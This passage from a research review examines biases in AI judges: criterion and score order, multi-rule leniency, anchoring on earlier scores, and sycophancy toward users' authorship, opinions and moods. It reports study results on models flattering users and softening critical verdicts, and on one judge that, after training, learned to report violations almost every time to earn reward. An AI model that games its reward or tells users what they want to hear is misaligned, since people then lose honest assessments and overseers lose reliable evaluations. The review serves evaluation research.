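| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

A gap of 0.3 would result if 30 in every 100 stories scored one point higher in the best position than in the worst. These two positions are the extremes, so an ordinary change of order would usually matter less.

A criterion's position in the prompt doesn't shift scores in a consistent direction. When Qwen3.5-9B scored how engaging a story was, its score was 0.52 points above its average if that criterion came first and 0.25 points below if it came fourth. Other judges and criteria had different patterns, so a user can't correct for position by adding a fixed amount.

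Rotation also doesn't show whether a score depends on which criterion comes just before it. In a rotated list, each criterion only follows one of its two neighbors from the original list. A Williams square, which Li and Ding used to order items within a batch, would put each criterion directly after each of the others. The judges also wrote their scores in list order, so every score after the first was written with the earlier ones in context.

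Averaging over the different orders improved the correlation with human scores only slightly, by 0.006 to 0.090, compared with repeating one fixed order equally often. The gain was statistically clear in six of twelve cases. Random orders worked about as well as rotated ones. A small gain makes sense because a fixed order tends to shift a criterion's scores for all the stories together, and correlation ignores such a shift.

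### The order of the possible scores

Xu and colleagues also tested one criterion at a time and changed the order in which the prompt described the scores from 1 to 5. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so a judge unaffected by position would choose the score in each position 20% of the time. When judging summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time.

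Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third.

On questions with four competing answers, averaging over ten orders of the scores gave a different winner from the usual order in 15% to 41% of cases. Ties may account for some of this. With a fixed order, a judge usually gives whole-number scores that barely vary between runs, so two answers can easily tie for first. Averaging over ten orders tends to separate them. That would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B's winner still changed in 21% to 38% of cases, even though the model had almost no preference for any position.

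### One rule alone or among 57

The studies so far changed the order of the questions. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), most of them at Princeton University, instead changed how many questions the judge saw. Six judges checked 500 exchanges between users and chatbots against 57 short rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one version, each rule had its own prompt. In the other, all 57 were in one prompt. Each judge ran both versions five times.

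In one exchange, a parent asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep, and wants a yes or no without a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot replies that melatonin is generally safe for short-term use, gives a typical dose, and adds that in the parent's place it would "probably try it for a few weeks". One of the rules is "Provide information without giving regulated advice".

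With only this rule in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation because the reply gave specific doses and a personal recommendation about a child's medication. With all 57 rules in the prompt, it considered the same recommendation, noted that the reply should perhaps have mentioned a pediatrician, and concluded, "I don't see major violations". Any regulated advice violates the rule, so the word "major" suggests that the judge was applying a higher threshold.

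Liao and colleagues count a reply that breaks any rule as breaking the whole list. With "yes" as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, a judge is inconsistent if

$$Y_{list} \neq \max(Y_1, Y_2, \dots, Y_{57})$$

where Y_list is its verdict on the whole list and Y₁ to Y₅₇ are its verdicts on the separate rules. In the melatonin case, the judge found no violation of rules such as "No topic is off limits" and "Be concise and conversational", but it did find one of the rule on regulated advice. The maximum is therefore 1, while the verdict on the whole list was 0.

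Across the study, showing the judge the whole list significantly changed the share of violations for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, depending on the judge, and nearly always lowered it. Many of the biggest changes were for rules about style, such as "Be warm", but every judge also found fewer violations of a rule against the chatbot pursuing objectives that nobody had given it.

This happened because the judges' verdicts on the individual rules changed, not because the judges combined those verdicts incorrectly. When they had to write a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the others.

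Sachdeva and Boudol's study offers some support from a different task. Most of the models rated the comments somewhat more hateful when asked the ten questions one at a time than when asked all ten together. The change was small for most models, but for MiniMax M2.5 it was about as large as the biggest effect of reversing the order.

### Does a longer list make a judge more lenient?

Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. A longer list has more rules on which the verdicts can differ, so inconsistency could rise even if judges became no more lenient about each rule. Suppose a judge excuses a violation it would otherwise have found on 2% of rules, whatever the length of the list, and finds no other violations. It would be inconsistent on 4% of exchanges with two rules and on 68% with 57. Liao and colleagues showed that random variation between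 runs can't explain the rise, but small, stable differences on many rules could.

"Lenient" here also means only more lenient than the same judge was when it saw one rule at a time. The study has no correct verdicts to compare against, and the single-rule verdicts may sometimes be too strict. For example, a judge that sees only "Be creative" might fault a plain answer to a factual question. The list also contains both "Be thorough but efficient" and "Be concise and conversational", and a sensible reader would interpret each in light of the other. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that courts interpret laws this way, but object that a judge model applies its own priorities, which nobody chose.

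Some evidence favors separate verdicts. According to Liao and colleagues, an earlier 2026 study by Pan and others found that judges did better at checking whether a reply met a set of criteria when they considered each criterion separately. For 57 rules, however, this takes 57 prompts instead of one.

### Which remedies worked?

Liao and colleagues first tried changing the instructions. The table shows how often each judge was inconsistent with a simple prompt, with a request to think through every rule, and with a requirement to write down a verdict on every rule:

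| Judge | Simple prompt | Think through each rule | Write a verdict on each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Written verdicts helped three judges, made two worse and left Gemma unchanged. The best result in the table is only 38.2%. Ranking the rules by importance, as OpenAI's original document does, made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.

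Training worked better. The researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole list matched its earlier verdicts on the separate rules. On new exchanges, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%, and Gemma's verdicts on individual rules hardly changed. The same training also made the smaller Qwen3-8B more consistent, but afterwards its verdict was almost always that a reply broke at least one rule. With 57 rules, at least one separate verdict is often "yes", so a judge can earn a high reward by reporting a violation nearly every time.

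The last remedy was to rewrite the rules with a program called RuleForge, in which one copy of Gemma revised them while another searched for cases that were still ambiguous. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges newly consistent, and made 4.0% inconsistent.

Both revisions added instructions about which rules take priority. One puts the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules, whereas in OpenAI's original document a user can't override the highest-ranking rules. Liao and colleagues consider both revisions valid readings of their simplified, unranked list, but say people should check any list the program produces. A parent who asks for an answer without a lecture about doctors has given an explicit instruction, so this revision could make a judge consistent by having it excuse the melatonin reply every time.

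## Do earlier scores in view change a new score?

A judge's prompt sometimes includes an earlier score for the same item. For example, a program that sends essays back until they pass may leave the last mark in the conversation, or a second judge may see the first judge's verdict. Unlike a history of yes-or-no verdicts on other items, an earlier score is about the item itself, so it may be useful evidence. It may also pull the new score toward itself for no good reason, which psychologists call anchoring.

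### The wheel experiment

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African, just after a wheel of fortune had stopped at either 10 or 65. The number was irrelevant to the question. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who had seen the 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen the 65 estimated 45%.

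Researchers often measure the effect with an anchoring index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{estimate}_{high} - \text{estimate}_{low}}{\text{anchor}_{high} - \text{anchor}_{low}}$$

An index of 0 means the number had no influence, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the number did. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated the experiment with six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% instead of sampling answers, once with a 10 in the prompt and once with a 65. It also asked about other groups of countries, in case the original experiment was in the models' training data. The higher number usually raised the average answer, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

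### Scores after a failed attempt

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether an earlier score affects a judge in the same way. They used 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts to be "competent but not exceptional". Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking guide.
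- The prompt also described the text as a revision.
- The prompt described the text as a revision and added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score.

The earlier scores were random numbers below 3.99, so every one was a fail and none had anything to do with the text's quality. Each model scored each text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures, for 192,000 calls in total. About 96% of them produced a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first:

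| Judge | Change in average score | 95% confidence interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
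| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though two of the drops were tiny. Claude's drop was 14% of the scale. As a share of the scale, this is about twice the standard deviation of repeat noise that Yagubyan found in two GPT models, and averaging repeated calls would not remove it. The two increases in pass rate at the bottom are within the margin of error.

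The change in pass rate depends on the size of the shift in scores and on how many texts are near the pass mark. DeepSeek-R1's scores fell further than Qwen's, but its pass rate fell only half as much.

The average drop also varied with the type of text, from 0.05 points for code reviews to about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. Temperature made no clear difference. Because the study used only one text per task, its estimates are more precise for these 20 texts than for others. Claude's wide interval reflects large differences between texts.

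A score near the maximum can fall further than it can rise, so random changes could look like a downward shift. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 in the first condition. Fifty of these averages fell, and the mean change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so the upper limit of the scale can't be the whole explanation.

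### A pull toward the number or news of a failure?

Kapetanovic and colleagues call this effect anchoring, but the main experiment can't show that the number itself pulled the scores down. A judge might mark a text down because an earlier judge had rejected it, whatever the exact score. The attempt number could also have had an effect, since a fourth attempt suggests three failures. Anchoring should also raise a new score when earlier scores are high, but the experiment included no high earlier scores.

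Two smaller tests varied the earlier score while GPT-4.1 judged a single text at temperature zero. In both, the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9, with 100 runs for each. If the earlier score acts as an anchor, a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does.

The first test used a piece of creative writing. Its average score was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt described it as a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt gave the attempt number and an earlier score. The size of the earlier score hardly seemed to matter. The probability that the new score began with a 4 was almost exactly 100% whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, compared with 7% with no extra information.

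This looks like a reaction to the failure rather than the number, but the measure is coarse. The judge could give scores such as 4.2 or 4.5, which a probability based on the first digit treats as the same. Once that probability reaches 100%, it can't show any further effect of a lower number.

The second test used a summary and gave a different result. Each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27 points. If the relationship is a straight line, the summary would average about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 4.2 after one of 3.9, compared with 4.25 when the prompt contained no earlier score. Extending the line suggests that an earlier score of about 4.1 would have had no effect. This is close to the 4.25 that anchoring predicts, because an earlier score that matches the judge's own should not change it.

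However, an earlier score of 1.0 is also stronger evidence of poor work than a 3.9. A judge that used the earlier score as evidence would produce the same slope, so even this result doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Wrong labels in a compliance check

A test with labels instead of scores gives better evidence that judges move toward judgments they are shown. Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip used 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had labeled each sample as compliant, drifting toward prohibited content, or prohibited. An earlier classifier based on Llama 3 had matched the human label on 219 samples and differed from it on 222.

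GPT-4.1 then judged the samples with and without a wrong label in the prompt. For samples the classifier had mislabeled, the researchers showed the classifier's own label. For the others, they picked one of the two wrong labels at random.

| Samples | GPT-4.1's verdict | No label shown | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 that the classifier got wrong | Correct | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| | Same as the wrong label | 65.8% | 81.5% |
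| 219 that the classifier got right | Correct | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| | Same as the wrong label | 11.4% | 18.7% |

In the second group, accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points and agreement with the wrong label in the prompt rose by 7.3, so nearly all the new errors matched that label. If the label had only confused the judge, the new errors would have been spread over both wrong answers. The judge becoming stricter overall wouldn't explain this either, because the wrong label could be milder or harsher than the correct one.

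Describing the case as a revision, without showing a label, made almost no difference. The researchers tested this only on the first group, where GPT-4.1 was correct 23.0% of the time. The version with the label also included an attempt number, so the label wasn't the only difference between the two versions, but an attempt number could hardly lead a judge to one particular wrong answer.

The study measures only the harm from wrong labels. The real classifier was right about half the time, and a judge that leans toward its label would probably do better on the samples the classifier got right. Showing the classifier's actual labels could therefore hurt accuracy overall, help it or make no difference. GPT-4.1 also did poorly when shown no label, matching the human label on only 49% of the 441 samples, about as often as the classifier did.

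### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions, using GPT-4.1 and the same summary as before. In one, they told the judge to analyze each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and any mention of revision.

| Instructions | Average with no earlier score | Average with a low earlier score | Shift | Effect of one extra point in the earlier score |
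|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither step-by-step reasoning nor the warning reduced the shift, because both raised the score that the summary got without an earlier score. Step-by-step reasoning added 0.21 points without an earlier score and almost nothing with one, so the shift grew. The warning raised both averages by about the same amount. Someone who tested the warning only on prompts with an earlier score would see the average rise from 3.82 to 4.04 and might conclude that it had removed half the shift.

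The warning stopped the size of the earlier score from affecting the new one, but the new score still fell by almost half a point. The judge may have ignored the number as instructed but still reacted to the summary's earlier failure.

The warning worked better in the compliance check. On the samples the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the warning was 74.4% both with and without a wrong label in the prompt. Adding the wrong label still turned 7 of 163 correct verdicts wrong, compared with 17 of 167 under the usual instructions. On the samples the classifier had got wrong, the warning only cut the label's effect by about half. Seeing the label made GPT-4.1 repeat it 7.7 percentage points more often with the warning and 15.8 points more often without it.

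With step-by-step reasoning, seeing a wrong label lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on the samples that the classifier had got right. This drop isn't clearly different from the usual 7.8 points, and accuracy without a label was also lower than usual, at 68.0%.

The type of answer may explain the better result for labels, but the two tests also differ in subject and in what the earlier verdict implied. A single summary is too little evidence to conclude that warnings never help with numerical scores.

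### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would need high earlier scores as well as low ones, numbers with no connection to quality, and prompts that are otherwise identical. Suppose a judge gives a text an average of 3.5 out of 5 when the prompt contains nothing else. The possible explanations then predict different results:

| Added to the prompt | Judge drawn toward any number | Judge reacts to an earlier failure | Judge reacts to the word "revision" |
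|---|---|---|---|
| "Revision, earlier score 2" | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| "Revision, earlier score 5" | Higher | No change | Lower |
| "Revision, earlier score hidden" | No change | No change | Lower |
| "Page 2" | Lower | No change | No change |
| "Page 5" | Higher | No change | No change |

A real judge could do more than one of these things at once, and the differences between rows would then show how much each contributes. A judge might also treat a high earlier score as evidence that the work is good. It would then give a higher score after a 5 but ignore the page numbers.

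Two studies have used parts of this design, but with factual questions instead of scoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 questions. The sentence contained a low number, a high number, or a string of X's of the same length in tokens. The models then chose from nine possible answers.

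All four models gave lower answers on average after low numbers and higher answers after high ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average answer fell by 14% of the range of options after a low number and rose by 20% after a high one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 6% and rose by 2%. The prompts differed from the control prompt only in the number, so the number must have caused these shifts. This is clear evidence of anchoring, though in small models from 2024.

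*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models on 50 questions. The prompts included a number that was either 1.5 times the correct answer or the correct answer divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other to a reliable source. A judge that responds only to useful evidence should ignore the random number but may reasonably use the one from the reliable source.

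With the random numbers, the anchoring index (on a logarithmic scale) was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and about 0.04 for GPT-OSS-120B. It was 0.95 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, so that model's estimates were typically more than twice as large after the high number as after the low one.

When the models were asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen improved, with its index falling to 0.34, but GPT-OSS got worse, with its index rising to 0.20.

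These results are encouraging for newer models, but they may not carry over to scoring. GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the pilot questions without the hints, so it had little need for them on those questions. A judge scoring an essay has no correct score to recall, so earlier scores may influence it more.

### Anchoring in general estimation

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ran a broader test with eleven models and 100 questions. For 60 of the questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for the answer itself. They put an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114," before each of the other 40.

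The share of questions classed as anchored ranged from 22% to 61% across models. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the highest share. The two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest, at 22% and 25%.

The figures for the two kinds of question mean different things. A higher-or-lower question counted as anchored if the answers after the high and low numbers differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. Among people, the index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. The models' use of the high and low numbers may have been reasonable, because a person who asks whether the answer is above 2,500 seems to think that 2,500 is plausible.

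Huang and colleagues compared answers with and without each irrelevant statement. A question counted as anchored if the average answer changed significantly and the typical change was more than 20%, whether or not the answers moved toward the number. Repeat noise also makes the typical change larger, since two sampled answers can differ even when the statement has no effect.

The researchers also tried several remedies on two small models. Asking the models to think carefully before answering did not help overall. In a longer procedure, the researchers told the model to work out its own criteria as if it had never seen a reference value, and then to answer again. This lowered the share of anchored questions from 35% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B but left it at about 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. For both models, it helped only with the higher-or-lower questions and worsened the results for irrelevant statements.

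### Where in the model does the number have its effect?

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can test where the anchor matters. Huang and colleagues used a method called activation patching on ten questions that had anchored Llama-3.1-8B:

1. They ran the model normally and saved its internal values, called activations, at every layer.
2. They ran it again after adding random noise to important words, including the anchor, which disrupted the answer.
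3. They put back a single saved activation and measured how far the answer returned to normal. A large recovery means that the activation matters for the answer.

The anchor's activations mattered only in the first half of the model's 32 layers. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is "shallow", meaning it happens early in processing.

Owusu and colleagues found that the layers involved in the anchor's effect depend on the model. They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the effect, then tested whether the most important connections were enough to reproduce it. In the two Llama models, these connections were concentrated in the earlier layers, which fits the earlier result. In the two Qwen models, they were in the middle and later layers.

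About two thirds of the most important 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, which suggests that each model handles both in much the same way. Neither study tested a judge scoring a piece of work, so they can't show whether an earlier failing score acts through these connections or through the model's understanding of what a fail means.

### A model's own earlier ratings

The earlier score may also be the judge's own. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-4 scored news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts.

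The first score probably influenced the second, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it, because a judge with one overall impression of a summary would give similar scores for everything even if it couldn't see the earlier ones. A second test addressed this by changing the order, and GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a slightly lower rank correlation with the experts' when it scored coherence last (0.37) than when it scored coherence first (0.40). Stureborg and colleagues also accept that some influence is legitimate, since a summary that is poor in one respect is more likely to be poor in another.

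Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, studied confidence ratings and preregistered the prediction that models would become more confident as they built on their own earlier answers. Three models each answered 15 questions and then four neutral follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" In a control condition, the models answered the same question five times in fresh contexts.

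The prediction failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points, mostly on open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. Even Claude's fall may not be due to anchoring, because the conversation contained its full explanations as well as its earlier confidence, and explaining an answer can reveal its weak points.

The study also reports changes in calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In the control condition, where each run had a fresh context, Gemini's error fell from 0.327 on the first run to 0.005 on the second and stayed there. The drop is more likely to reflect a measure that is unstable with so few questions than a natural improvement that a continuous conversation prevents, which is how Harshavardhan describes it. Gemini can't have learned from earlier runs in separate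 contexts, and the other two models' errors also fell sharply between independent runs. If the measure is unstable, the changes within conversations are hard to trust as well.

### When an earlier score should count

An earlier score from a competent judge is evidence about the item, and ignoring it can make the new score worse. If two scores are equally free of bias and their errors are independent, the best estimate weights each by how precise it is:

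$$\text{best estimate} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Here x₁ and x₂ are the scores, and each σ is the typical error of that score. If the earlier judge gave an essay 5, the new judge would have given it 7, and both are equally precise, the best estimate is 6. If the earlier judge's typical error is twice the new judge's, the best estimate is 6.6. A random score should get no weight, but the judges in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues had no way to detect that the earlier scores were random.

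Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested how a correct score in the prompt affects a model's own score. On a scale of 1 to 4, three models scored 98 health research papers that experts had already scored. The prompt included a score attributed to another AI model and told the scoring model to move away from it only if the paper contained substantial evidence. When the supplied score was the experts' own, accuracy rose in all seven combinations of model and prompt, for example from 64% to 84% for the largest Llama model.

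To find out whether the judges were just copying, Preiss and Yang also supplied every score from 1 to 4 for each paper. In the main setup, which used Llama-3.1-8B, the judge's score matched the supplied one 32% of the time, only slightly more than the 25% expected from a judge that ignored it. The correlation between supplied and final scores was 0.32, so the supplied scores did pull the final score up or down somewhat.

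The judge sometimes gave a wrong score even with the correct one in view. In the same setup, it matched the experts' score on 144 of the 294 reviews without help, but no longer matched it on 51 of these after seeing that score. A pull toward the score in view can't explain these changes, because the judge had already given that score on its own. Variation between repeated runs and the longer prompt are more likely causes.

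Letting an earlier score influence a new one is a problem when someone later treats the two as independent. Suppose a teacher plans to average the scores of two judges who would separately give 5 and 7, for an average of 6. If the second judge sees the 5 and gives a 6 instead, the average is 5.5, and the first judge's opinion has counted for three quarters of the result.

An earlier score in view can also make a judge look more reliable than it is in a test of intra-rater reliability. If a judge's repeat noise is as large as the real differences between essays, two independent rounds of its scores have a correlation of 0.50. If the first score stays in view and the second moves a quarter of the way toward it, roughly the effect in the test with the summary, the correlation rises to 0.69, even though the judge's repeat noise has not changed.

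## Does what users say about themselves or their work change the score?

People who paste their own work into a chat often comment on the work or on themselves. A student might write "I wrote this essay", "I'd give it a 9" or "I've had a terrible week", and after seeing the score might add "I think it deserves more". Like an earlier score that the judge can see, each remark could be useful information or could pull the judge toward what the student wants to hear. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user's views or wishes more than it should.

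A judge's score may change with one kind of user remark but not another. *Syco-bench*, an online benchmark, has four tests. One measures how much a model favors an idea credited to the user over one credited to someone else, and another measures how far the model's position follows the user's. Models' results on the four tests were only weakly related, so a good result on one is little evidence about the others.

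Most experiments on this subject measured yes-or-no verdicts, multiple-choice answers or the wording of replies. No published experiment appears to have varied a user's numerical rating of a fixed piece of work and recorded the judge's numerical score.

### Feedback on poems and arguments

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They repeated each request with a remark added, such as "I really like the poem", "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judged whether each new comment was more positive than the one the same assistant had given without a remark.

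The comments were often more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. This measure used written comments rather than scores, and it was coarse, because 85% of comments could become more positive even if each became only slightly warmer.

Warmer wording also doesn't necessarily mean a better assessment. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human-written replies in a more receptive style, which included showing at the start that the writer had listened. A standard set of sycophancy indicators flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. A teacher can tell a student "you've clearly worked hard on this" and still fail the essay, so an experiment on scores has to record them directly rather than infer them from the tone of the feedback.

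### Claiming authorship

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared what seven models wrote about a person's behavior with what they wrote to that person. It used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one version, the prompt asked the model to comment on the narrator's actions. In the other, the model received the same post as a message from the user, with nothing added. GPT-4.1 then classified each reply by whether it implied that the person had acted wrongly, so the study measured verdicts inferred from prose.

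When the models replied to the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical verdicts, GPT-5 dropped 40.6% and Llama 3.3 dropped 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 4% or less for these three models. Random variation between repeats would have produced changes in both directions, so it can't be the main cause.

However, only one version asked for an evaluation. A model that receives a story without a question may respond sympathetically without giving a verdict, whoever the story is about. The difference therefore combines the effect of authorship with the effect of not being asked. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) shows that the request itself matters. It sent models the same user message with and without "What do you think?" at the end. Overall, the question led GPT-5.4 and a Qwen model to give more praise and a Claude model to give slightly less, though the Claude model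 gave more of the excessive kind.

The "I wrote" test by Sharma and colleagues is still the cleaner test of authorship because it kept the request the same, although its models are long out of date.

Crediting the work to someone else can also bias a model's judgment. In the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, models' agreement with identical texts changed when the prompt named a fictional author. It dropped sharply when the author was "a person from China", even for the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose agreement fell by up to 75% on topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty. If a model scores an essay higher when it is credited to the user than to a stranger, the model may be favoring the user or marking down that particular stranger.

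Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that model judges can also be more lenient toward work presented as their own.

### Rating one's own work

The experiments closest to a student saying "I'd give it a 9" tested answers and factual claims rather than scores. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional subjects. Some prompts began with a student's guess, such as "Is it" followed by one of the answers, and others mentioned two answers the student was considering.

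The accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student suggested the correct answer and fell by up to 15 when the student suggested a wrong one. For GPT-4o, the gap between the best and worst conditions was about 8 points. The table shows how often each model changed the answer it had given without a suggestion:

| Model | Changed to an answer the student mentioned | Changed to another answer |
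|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 2.8% |

The changes favored the student's answers too strongly to be random. Larger models changed less, but GPT-4.1 followed students more often than the older GPT-4o did, so a newer model isn't necessarily more resistant.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured smaller shifts than a complete change of answer. They wrote prompts about 349 claims, for example that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious, with users who ranged from skeptical to convinced. Two judge models estimated how much confidence in the claim each prompt and each reply expressed. If v is the user's apparent confidence and c is the confidence expressed in the reply, then

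$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

Here α is specific to each claim, and β is how far the reply moves, in log-odds, when the user's stance moves by one unit. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. For a model with a score of 28, if the user's confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the confidence expressed in the reply rises from 50% to about 65%.

In ordinary conversation, current flagship models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted instead of discussing it, Fable 5's score rose to 19 and the range for flagship models rose to 17–70. Marking an essay is also a task, so a model that resists users' opinions in conversation might still follow them when it scores.

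The exact figures depend on which of two models wrote the prompts. In conversation, every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on the prompts by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than any single score.

### Disclosing feelings or identity

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the model about the user's mood. They added a note to the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the conversation, describing how the user had been feeling lately. They presented the post as the user's own both with and without the note, so this comparison avoids the problem of the missing request.

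Every mood made the models drop more of their critical verdicts. Across the seven models, the rate rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Li and colleagues suggest that a negative mood acts as a sign of vulnerability. But joy had more than half the effect of loneliness, so much of the increase may come from including any personal detail about the user. A neutral note, such as one about the user moving house, would have tested this.

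The effect also depended on where the user's mood was mentioned. Claude's rate rose by 16 points when users mentioned their distress in an earlier message, but changed little when the note was in the system prompt.

On a second set of posts defending unpopular opinions, users' bad moods mostly led the models to avoid taking a position. When the user was angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no position rose by 63 points, although this figure comes from only about 38 posts. A judge that has to give a number can't avoid the question this way. It might raise the score, or keep the same score and soften its comments, but the study can't show which.

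Over time, users reveal much more than their mood. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 messages each. Five models then gave advice on personal conflicts with and without this chat history, and another model checked whether the advice suggested the person had done anything wrong.

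A short profile of the user, like those that memory features store, increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose 25% with the students' full conversations, but it also rose 15% with artificial conversations unrelated to the user. Much of the effect on that model may come from having any long conversation in its context.

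Information about a student's identity also changes written feedback. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that feedback for students described as having a learning disability focused on words and sentences and used simpler vocabulary. The comments were more nuanced when the prompt didn't mention a disability. Some adaptation may help the student, but comments only on word choice don't help them fix a weak argument.

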